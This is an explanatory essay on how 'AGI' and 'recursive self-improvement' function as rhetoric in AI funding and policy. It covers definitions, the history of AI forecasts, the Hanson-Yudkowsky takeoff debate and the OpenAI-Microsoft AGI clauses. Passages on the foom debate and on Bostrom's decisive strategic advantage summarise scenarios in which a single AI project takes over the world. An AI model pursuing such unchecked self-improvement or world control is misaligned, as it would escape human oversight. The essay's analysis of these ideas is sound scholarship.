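# How "AGI" and "recursive self-improvement" have been used as rhetoric in AI policy and investment debates

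## What the terms mean and what it is to call them rhetoric

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI to make better AI. In the strict sense, it means AI that designs and builds its own successor without people. Both terms began among researchers and futurists. Companies now use them to raise money and explain their spending, officials use them to argue for speed or for rules, and campaigners use them to argue for a pause. There is no agreed definition of AGI or test for it, and people often mean different things by RSI, so much of the argument is between people who interpret the same words differently.

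### The vocabulary

AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability. Automated AI research and recursive self-improvement are activities, an intelligence explosion is a change in the pace of progress, and the frontier is a position relative to competitors.

People were using the term "AGI" to argue about the direction of AI research before any large company had built a business on it. The term caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who thought their field had narrowed to systems like Deep Blue, which had beaten Garry Kasparov at chess but could do little else. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the term was a way to return to the original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took it as a put-down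 because it implied that only some of her colleagues were doing meaningful work.

The meaning of "AGI" has changed since then. One early test, the "coffee test", asked a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, and Mitchell says common definitions dropped the physical world, until AGI meant roughly what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defined AGI in its charter in terms of "most economically valuable work". Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, lists consciousness and emotions among the attributes of AGI, but no performance test could show that a machine has them. Even the modest definition "better than humans at cognitive tasks" is ambiguous. The essay *agi (disambiguation)* asks whether it means some humans or all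 of them, and whether falling in love is a cognitive task.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no general intelligence, artificial or natural, because different problems need different abilities and some of those abilities trade off against each other. Young children, for example, learn fast but plan badly. She called AGI "a very good marketing slogan". Her objection is to the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have more or less of. It doesn't rule out one system, or a group of them, doing most of the tasks people do.

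Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The economist Tom Cunningham (2026) collects definitions of this and related terms from 1965 onward in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They include one from 2010 by the philosopher David Chalmers, who put superintelligence at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* defined it as a system "much better than the best human at every cognitive task". AGI is a far lower bar, which a system could meet by doing ordinary people's jobs about as well as they do.

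Automated AI research means AI systems doing the engineering and research that produce new AI systems. The automation can be partial. Anthropic reported that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged as of May 2026, while people still chose most of the goals. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, therefore treats largely automated development under human direction as a separate scenario from full recursive self-improvement.

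RSI has a strict and a loose sense. Favaro and Clark use the strict one, a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and add that the company has not reached that point yet. The industry calls reaching it "closing the loop". In the loose sense, RSI is AI speeding up AI development with people still in charge. In *Import AI 460*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2026) called the strict kind "maximalist" RSI and the loose kind "prosaic" RSI. He thought prosaic RSI had started at Anthropic, on evidence he called suggestive and not conclusive, and he gave maximalist RSI a 60% chance by the end of 2028. The same issue can therefore be cited for the claim that RSI has begun or the claim that it has not, depending on which sense is meant.

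Journalists sometimes mix these senses. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) opened with Clark's forecast of a model that fully trains its successor, then applied the term RSI to a much weaker claim, the company's remark that AI was "contributing to speeding up" AI research. Helen Toner, director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, objects to the looser usage. She told TechCrunch (*RSI is the new AGI*, 2026) that labs are "just using AI for as much as they can", whereas the classic definition means that no humans are needed.

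The condition that no humans are needed can also be met to different degrees. Toner pointed to a scheme by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Cotra's lowest milestone, "adequacy", comes when AIs can barely keep research going without any people. "Parity" comes when losing the AIs would slow progress more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed the work up. A lab at adequacy would meet the wording of the strict definition of RSI, even though its research would still slow down without its staff.

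METR's economists stopped using the term "recursive self-improvement" after finding that writers meant different things by it. Some applied it to any feedback from a model's abilities to the making of better models, others only to feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential (growth whose percentage rate itself keeps rising), and others only to full autonomy. METR (2026) now asks how strong the feedback is instead. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, recalls an older and narrower meaning. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, used the term for a single AI rewriting the algorithm on which it was running. Such a program might change in moments, whereas a laboratory of AI researchers, however clever, has to run experiments and train a new model on a limited stock of chips.

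An intelligence explosion is the runaway acceleration that may follow recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good named it in 1965, and Chalmers later laid out the argument in steps: people will build AI of greater than human ability, such AI will build something far better again, and so superintelligence will come. The argument depends largely on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose AI systems that do AI research double their capability in twelve months, and the improved systems need only six months for the next doubling, then three, and so on. The total time never passes twenty-four months, however many doublings there are, and economists call this a mathematical singularity. If each doubling takes twelve months, growth is only exponential.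 If good ideas get harder to find faster than the AI systems improve, the doublings take twelve months, then fifteen, then nineteen, and progress slows even though AI does all the research.

So RSI in the strict sense does not guarantee an explosion. In a 2026 paper that Cunningham quotes, Davidson and colleagues say explosive growth depends on whether the feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. METR lists shortages of data, computing power and experiments among the factors that could stall an acceleration. Its researchers did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these factors and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

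The last word, "frontier", has the least content of its own. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, and a frontier lab is a company that builds such models. A model loses the label as more capable ones appear. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of twelve hours. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced a half-joking plan for slowing self-improvement in which the lab with the top-ranked model agrees not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else may. According to the remark in Willison (2026), the frontier then stands still "by definition", which is true only if the frontier is whichever model ranks first. Legislators need a fixed threshold, and they have usually based it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train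 a model.

### Truth, belief and effect

Scholars use "rhetoric" to mean the study of persuasion, which covers what a speaker is trying to achieve with a claim, with which audience, and by what means. Studying a claim as rhetoric doesn't imply that it is empty, as "that's just rhetoric" does in everyday speech. For example, someone who shouts "fire" in a theatre wants people to leave, and the warning may well be true.

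It is easy to confuse three questions about any such claim: whether it is true, whether the speaker believes it, and what effect it has. Anthropic's report of June 2026 shows how separate the answers can be. To support its claim, the company reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though it called that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the text. Fortune (2026) pointed out that a company worth almost $1 trillion was urging an industrywide pause while preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's own wording was more guarded, saying that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.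 An investor could take the claim as a reason to buy and a legislator could take it as a reason to intervene, but neither response would show whether the claim is correct.

Writers on all sides confuse whether a claim is true with why people make it or what effect it has. The same DeepLearning.AI article describes the fears of AI "doomsayers" as "at best unrealistic and at worst self-serving", which treats a self-serving motive as a worse kind of error, though a self-serving fear can be realistic. Some academic critics combine these questions by definition. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that AGI works as a "sociotechnical fiction" precisely because it is not technically feasible, and that promises of breakthroughs, revenue and geopolitical dominance speed up funding. The claim about funding is plausible, but such promises would speed up funding for a feasible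 technology just as well, so the claim does not depend on AGI being infeasible and is not evidence that it is.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

A field called the sociology of expectations studies the effects of such promises. Its scholars formed a network in 2002, and Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) introduced the field in an innovation journal with *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. They were writing about nanotechnology, energy and biotechnology. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, observe that promises matter most before a technology reaches the market, when its practical value is unproven but investment has to continue.

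The central finding comes from Van Lente's *Promising technology* (1993), which followed a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology and the worldwide race for high-definition television, and concluded that "promises are converted into requirements". *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes the mechanism. Somebody offers a vague picture of a possible world, and others take it seriously and work out which functions the technology would need. That list then justifies a protected space, meaning funds and a project whose staff can work before they have results. What they produce leads to a new, more definite promise, and the cycle starts again. The gap between promise and technology may shrink with repetition, but it does not always.

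Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, told a conference in Berkeley that recursive self-improvement (RSI) was a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the AI industry's spending. According to Efrati's *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*, Sekhon meant that RSI needs to happen to justify the expense. Once companies have committed the money, RSI changes from something AI might do one day into something their engineers have to deliver.

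A broad term helps to recruit allies. Borup and Konrad noticed that physicists, chemists and biochemists had grouped work they were already doing under the term "nanotechnology", and that some of them found the label a constraint as well as a help. "AGI" is similarly broad. Borup and Konrad also describe cycles of hype and disappointment, in which expectations grow, fade more or less suddenly, and sometimes grow back. They name information technology as one field where this had happened. Since information technology went on to change most of the world's offices, a collapse of expectations is weak evidence that they were unfounded.

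The theory also makes it harder to separate whether a claim is true from what effect it has. Promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) uses this argument, from Borup and colleagues, to analyse essays on AGI. Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of AGI can affect what it predicts, for example by persuading investors to pay for data centres. That investment can change when AGI arrives, but only if AGI is possible.

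### One sentence, three definitions

Take the sentence "AGI will arrive by 2027", and let the deadline be the end of that year.

If AGI means a system that passes a set of tests, whether it has arrived depends on which tests are in the set. Anthropic reports that models' scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and from about 20% to near the maximum in fifteen months on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. If the set contained only those two tests, AGI had arrived by mid-2026, but not if it also included the coffee test. Mitchell also objects that a machine with a human's exam score cannot necessarily do what a human with that score can do.

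If AGI means AI that does most paid work, the standard is far more demanding than passing an exam, because a great deal of paid work is physical. "Does" is also stricter than "could do", because employers have to buy the systems, reorganise around them and answer for their mistakes. A system could be capable of most office work in 2027 and still not be AGI by this definition.

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once adopted a profit definition of AGI, under which AGI has arrived when the developer's AI earns a fixed sum in profit. Profit depends on prices, the cost of chips and the number of competitors as much as on what the AI can do.

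In one hypothetical end to 2027, a very capable model passes every test in the set, but its developer is losing money because of a price war with rivals whose models are nearly as good. In another, a less capable model fails several of the tests, but its developer sells enough programming help for its profits to pass the threshold. In both scenarios, people still do most paid work.

| "AGI" means AI that ... | Able model, price war | Weaker model, high profits |
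|---|---|---|
| passes the set of tests | true | false |
| does most paid work | false | false |
| earns the set profit | false | true |

*Whether "AGI will arrive by 2027" comes out true in two imagined outcomes*

A speaker who leaves the definition of AGI open can win support using a demanding definition and later claim success using an easier one. The speaker need not be trying to deceive anyone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that he and his interviewer would probably not agree even on the year. The same forecast about AGI can lead an investor to expect profits and an employee to expect redundancy. The differing definitions also make AGI hard to regulate. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that a regulation that fits all of them is "simply impossible".

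## Early promises about thinking machines, 1956–2014

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 grant application in which John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a workshop at Dartmouth College the next summer. They thought ten people working for two months could make a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language and improve themselves. The foundation gave them $7,500, a little over half of what they wanted.

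The forecasts soon became bolder. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had both attended the workshop, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years, and in 1967 Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Minsky's forecast was harder to check than the chess one, which named an event and a date, because he did not say what would count as a solution. According to the discussion guide *Superintelligence Reading Group*, which summarises a history of the field by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, early forecasters rarely considered whether such machines would be dangerous.

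Governments paid for much of this work and gradually lost patience with it. In 1966 a committee advising American agencies found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and funding for it largely stopped. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not had the major impact its researchers had promised, and Britain withdrew support from most of its university groups. The US military's research agency, DARPA, also spent less on AI in the mid-1970s, though missed promises were only part of the reason. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that Congress had reminded the agency in 1970 that its first duty was to the armed forces, and that a new director set out in 1975 to keep its research focused on them.

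### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion was a claim of a different kind. He had presented it in talks in 1962 and 1963, according to a note of his that the blog post *Good 1964* reproduces. The argument that Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
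2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and it would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first three steps hold almost by definition. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to build something better than itself. The fourth step also needs the proportionality thesis that Chalmers later spelled out, because otherwise a series of machines can keep getting better without getting much better. For example, Good's premises allow a series in which the first machine designs a successor 50% more capable than itself, the successor manages a gain of 25%, the next one 12.5%, and so on. Each machine improves on its designer, but none reaches two and a half times the ability of the first.

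Ordinary engineering gives some reason to expect diminishing returns from self-improvement. Chipmakers repeatedly doubled the number of transistors on a chip for decades, but each generation cost more to develop than the last. There may also be firmer limits. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) analyses those that computation places on self-improving programs. On the other hand, progress in chips stayed exponential because the industry kept increasing its research effort, and machines that could do research would increase that effort too.

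Good was a Bayesian, someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief to revise as evidence comes in. According to Gizmodo, he gave even the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from any evidence. His claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow was oddly certain for a Bayesian. He was more careful about the date, estimating that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not in the twentieth century. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes this estimate, along with his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

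Good's paper opened with the statement that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In 1998 he still expected an intelligence explosion, but he wrote that the statement dated from the Cold War and that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction".

### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American reply

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. The machines would run many processors in parallel and draw logical inferences. Watkins writes in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* that their operating systems were meant to "ferret out what the user wanted and then do it". *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

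*Project START* names the MCC research consortium in the United States, ESPRIT in Europe and Alvey in Britain as responses to "Japan's challenge". DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, spending an extra $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993. The agency's whole budget in 1981 was $576 million. DARPA planned to advance chips, computer architecture and AI software together until the combination produced machine intelligence.

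Roland and Shiman describe how the Japanese project helped DARPA get this money. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, thought several technologies were ripe and needed a lot of money. He took the idea to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was unveiling its plans. Cooper came to believe that the Fifth Generation was no major threat to the United States, both because he thought Japan mainly wanted machines to translate languages and because of the technology it had chosen. But the project gave him "a potent political lever for attracting new money", and he tied Kahn's plan both to the Reagan administration's military build-up and to worries in Congress about Japanese competition.

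This is unusually direct evidence that an official invoked a race he did not much fear, though it comes from a history that relies partly on interviews conducted a decade later. Others were sincerely alarmed, including Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory. Kahn's own case for the research did not depend on Japan.

Neither programme produced a thinking machine. In June 1992 The New York Times, in a report that Watkins reprints, described the Fifth Generation as "fizzling to a close". The Japanese government was offering to give the software away, even to foreigners, but Japan's computer industry had little use for it because the market had changed direction since 1982. The project had trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers. Its head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said that critics had first called it too reckless and now complained that it had missed its grand goals.

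Strategic Computing had some notable technical successes, but it never achieved machine intelligence, and the Japanese lead that had helped to justify the spending never appeared. The program's managers dropped the weaker parts, continued the stronger ones as "high performance computing", and replaced the old goal with a set of "grand challenges". This closely fits Borup and Konrad's cycle, in which a funded project leads to a new promise.

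### The origins of "AGI" and "seed AI"

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in an argument for arms control, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote the paper for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in practically any industrial or military operation, whether or not the systems are conscious.

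Gubrud thought that the supply of people, more than of materials, had limited arms production in the Cold War. Machines that could replace people would remove that limit, and a factory that ran itself could build more factories. Output would double repeatedly, so a country that started one doubling late would have half as many weapons as its rival. Each side would have a strong reason to start first, and perhaps to strike first. Gubrud worked this out for self-replicating nanotechnology and expected the same pattern, at a slower pace, from factories run by AI. He wanted countries to ban weapons in space and open their territory to inspection while they were still at peace. But he noted that arms control "has no natural constituency other than public anxiety about the danger of war".

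Gubrud had used the term to warn governments, but the researchers who made it popular arrived at it separately and hoped to build the machines. Around 2002 Shane Legg suggested it to Ben Goertzel as the title for a book of essays on machines with broad abilities, which came out in 2007. That year Goertzel, of the companies Novamente and Biomind, also wrote about the role of AGI in "cybernetic immortality" for Terasem Movement's *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*.

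Around 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky began using "seed AI" for a program that could understand and rewrite its own design, and "recursive self-improvement" for the repeated improvements it would then make to itself. He had helped found the Singularity Institute, a charity whose purpose came from Good's argument. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with Good and states the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

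### Hanson and Yudkowsky on a sudden takeoff

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts about "foom", their word for an AI's ability going from modest to far beyond everyone else's in weeks or hours. Yudkowsky thought it likely that a single AI would do this. Hanson mainly objected to the idea that one small project could pull so far ahead of the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

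Hanson opened by imagining a venture capitalist reading the business plan of UberTool, a company that would use its tools to improve its tools and sell almost nothing until it was ready to enter and dominate most industries. The possible gain was so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify investing, and Hanson asked what could convince the investor that such a chance existed. Yudkowsky said he would distrust such a company if it talked about discounted cash flows, because people who really believed in the plan would not act that way.

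The nearest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and his tools did not seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

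Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not changed his team's brains, whereas an AI could write a better algorithm for storing memories, install it in itself, and think better from then on. He compared ordinary progress to a bond whose owner spends the interest, so that the total received, y, grows in a straight line (y = mt). If the owner reinvests the interest, growth depends on what has already accumulated (dy/dt = my), and y rises exponentially. Yudkowsky used these equations to explain why he didn't expect past trends to continue once AI could work on itself, though he did not believe that such equations could describe a real AI.

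His evidence that the returns would not collapse came from evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and successive advances among our ancestors did not each take ten times as long as the one before. That is some evidence against steeply diminishing returns up to the human level, but Good's explosion would happen above that level, where there is no evolutionary record.

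Hanson later answered with his own analogy, comparing minds to cities. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city fits together, but nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to produce a city vastly better than all others. Cities work because people got many details right, and Hanson thought the same was true of minds. In 2008 both men had to argue largely from analogies, but AI companies' reports on their own research are now relevant to the question.

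They also disagreed about the effects of talking this way. Hanson wrote that any new technology can be described as a winner-take-all total war, and that this description tends to come true because a group that thinks its rivals are fighting a total war may have to fight one too. He pointed to "a vast graveyard of wasteful government projects" that people had justified by the need to win a technological race. Yudkowsky protested that he had never used a phrase as inflammatory as "total tech war". He also thought that talk could create a winner-take-all contest only if sharing technology would otherwise have prevented one. With AI, he expected one project to make a discovery that would let it take over the world even if everyone had been sharing until then. Their disagreement about race talk therefore depended on their disagreement about takeoff, because the way people describe AI beforehand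 matters less the more sudden the jump is.

### Bostrom's strategic advantage and the sale of DeepMind

Bostrom (1997) set out a case for expecting superintelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century. His 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, added the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for one project to take control of the world. Whether a project gets one depends largely on how far ahead it is and on how long AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence. A project with a month's lead would finish that transition before its nearest rival began if it took a week, but the same lead would matter little if it took ten years. Gubrud had considered a lead of this kind in 1997 and thought it unlikely that any country would ever have one.

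Anyone who believes the first project could rule the world has a reason to want to be first, and advocates of a race with China later argued along these lines. Bostrom, however, feared that competing projects would skimp on safety, and he wanted developers to cooperate and work for everyone's benefit. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* quotes his comparison of humanity to "small children playing with a bomb". It attributes his influence to how he organized ideas that might otherwise have stayed on the fringes of the internet.

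By the time the book came out, these ideas had already attracted investors. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, which was hard to sell to investors who wanted a product. That summer Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's conference in San Francisco, where they hoped to meet Peter Thiel, one of the institute's main donors. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, became an early backer. Elon Musk and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who both worried about the dangers of AI, also invested. Musk said in 2014 that he invested to keep an eye on the field, not to make a return.

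Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. DeepMind had no well-known commercial product. Its best-known result was a program that learned to play seven Atari games from the images on the screen and beat a human expert at three of them. The price is a poor measure of what Google thought AGI was worth, because large technology companies were competing for the few specialists in neural networks and DeepMind employed dozens of them. Even so, Google paid about as much for a company whose declared aim was AGI as Japan had spent on the Fifth Generation project in ten years, before adjusting for inflation. As part of the deal, Google agreed to set up an ethics board for the technology.

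## AGI in OpenAI's mission and its contract with Microsoft, 2015–2026

OpenAI began as a non-profit research organisation in December 2015, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Google had bought DeepMind almost two years earlier. Musk worried about one company owning the intellectual property for AGI, according to Kahn's *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (2019). The term "AGI" does not appear in the founding statement (OpenAI, 2015), which set the goal of advancing "digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders wrote that it was hard to predict when "human-level AI" might come within reach. OpenAI's definition of AGI comes from the Charter it published in April 2018, although the Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* dates it to the founding.

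OpenAI reserved the term AGI in its Charter for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but did not explain whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages. The standard may also change over time. As machines take over a kind of work, its price tends to fall and people move to jobs that machines still do badly, so economically valuable work increasingly consists of what humans do better than machines.

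In the Charter, OpenAI accepted a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, an obligation to put humanity's interests first. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and did not appoint an outsider to judge how close any project was. The Charter's definition of AGI was workable for a mission but too loose for a contract, and fifteen months later OpenAI signed a contract that depended on how AGI was defined.

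### Capped profits and a warning about money

By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that donations would not pay for enough computing power. It later said it had estimated that building AGI would require raising about $10 billion. It created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, under the non-profit's control, and capped what investors could earn. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit (OpenAI 2019).

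A cap that high matters only if the company makes extraordinary profits, and OpenAI told Kahn that AGI was certain to be worth many times the cap. In 2020 Altman said that OpenAI, if it succeeded, could maybe "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", which is roughly everything that anyone on Earth could ever reach. He thought that value should not go to one group of investors. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which defends the non-profit's control over the company, quotes the remark.

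OpenAI also offered the expectation of AGI in place of a business plan. It wrote that it hoped to work out how to make a return "only once we've created safe AGI". In the operating agreement of the subsidiary Microsoft invested in, it warned investors that they might never see a profit and would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* quotes OpenAI's reason, which was that the role of money after AGI might be hard to predict.

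Companies put warnings in investment documents partly to protect themselves from later complaints, and OpenAI's warning was blunt about the risk. OpenAI also told investors that its product might be powerful enough to disrupt the use of money, which was a very large promise. By the time of NDTV's report, SoftBank was leading a funding round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion.

### The licence to "pre-AGI" technology

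In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its "pre-AGI technologies". Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman, told Kahn that licensing was meant to fund building AGI, and that OpenAI could refuse any license that went against its mission. The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as a trial exhibit. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the contract's definition of AGI, which is worded almost the same as the Charter's.

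OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence and other commercial terms would not cover such a system. OpenAI stated both terms on its website, in a passage reproduced in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*. An early declaration would therefore have let OpenAI keep its most valuable technology to itself or sell it elsewhere, while Microsoft was better off with a late declaration or none.

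The board's power was awkward to use, though, because OpenAI still needed Microsoft's money and servers. In 2022, according to notes by Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, the goal people inside the company cited most was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman had told her the goal was important for keeping Microsoft's investment. The columnist Matt Levine imagined in 2023 that if the board acted anyway, OpenAI would pay its investors their capped return and go back to working for humanity, and the investors would have no legal recourse. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, calls this his favourite commentary on the subject.

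It is less clear how much the prospect of AGI mattered to Microsoft. AI Now Institute (2024) describes AGI as a driver of continued investment and a marketing and recruitment tool. Microsoft's internal emails, which GeekWire read among more than 200 court documents, support this only in part. In early 2018 Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, wrote that he had visited OpenAI and seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI". By June 2019 the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training models, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said Scott's email explained why he wanted the deal. Amy Hood, the finance chief, expected the real money to come from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and thought OpenAI's profit cap was too high to constrain anyone much. Musk's side selected these documents for a lawsuit, so they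 are a partial record, but in them AGI matters less than competition with Google and cloud sales. When Altman announced the deal publicly, he called the creation of AGI the most important technological development in human history.

Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued OpenAI in 2024. His complaint, which The Decoder quotes, said GPT-4 was "an AGI algorithm" and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. The board had not declared that OpenAI had reached AGI, and Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* reports that Musk asked the court to rule that it had. The article also notes that a Google DeepMind paper had rated models of this kind as "emerging" AGI, the lowest of its levels. Musk owned a competitor, xAI, so OpenAI's rivals could also gain from an early finding of AGI. In May 2026 a federal jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI in the dispute,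 according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, and the verdict did not settle whether GPT-4 was AGI.

### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft contained a financial test for AGI. According to a summary Willison reproduces, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled. OpenAI had put those profits at about $100 billion in documents it gave investors.

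The figure came from the caps on investors' returns, not from any measure of intelligence. In effect, OpenAI could not reach AGI until its technology could earn enough to pay its early backers everything they were owed. Microsoft had good reason to want this condition. In planning documents from early 2023, it targeted $92 billion in returns on about $13 billion of investment, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

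The test made it much harder for OpenAI to declare AGI early, since the company was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. OpenAI also had less to gain from an early declaration. The Decoder, citing a source, reports that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI.

The reported wording differs in two ways from the common shorthand "AGI means $100 billion in profit". First, "only when" makes the profits a necessary condition but not necessarily a sufficient one, and The Decoder describes them as an addition to the requirement that the AI outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. Second, the wording refers to an ability to generate profits, which a system can have before it has earned anything.

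A chatbot that is worse than a competent employee at most jobs could still earn $100 billion in profits if enough people subscribed to it. It would be AGI under the shortened definition but not under the Charter, nor under the contract if that required both the profits and the performance.

If OpenAI built a system that outperformed people at nearly everything and gave it away, the system would be AGI under the Charter, which has no condition about price. If the contract's definition were based only on profits earned, the system would not be AGI, and Microsoft would keep its licence because OpenAI had shared the benefits so widely. If the definition were based on the ability to earn profits, the system could qualify, but someone would have to estimate what it would have earned at a hypothetical price, so including a dollar figure would not remove the need for judgement.

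### The expert panel

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit structure with ordinary shares, of which Microsoft held about 27%, worth about $135 billion. The companies also agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

The terms that OpenAI (2025) published also made less depend on whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that came after AGI. Its exclusive rights would still end with AGI, and it would lose its share of OpenAI's revenue once the panel verified AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at verification or in 2030, whichever came first.

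OpenAI still stood to gain from declaring AGI early. The revenue share was 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, so a successful declaration would have saved OpenAI $20 on every $100 of sales. Microsoft, which owned 27% of OpenAI, would have had a claim on about $5.40 of that and lost the rest. Microsoft did have one reason to want AGI declared sooner. The new terms let it pursue AGI without OpenAI, but it had to keep any such models that used OpenAI's technology below certain limits on computing power until OpenAI declared AGI. Those limits were well above the scale of the leading models of the time, so this probably mattered little.

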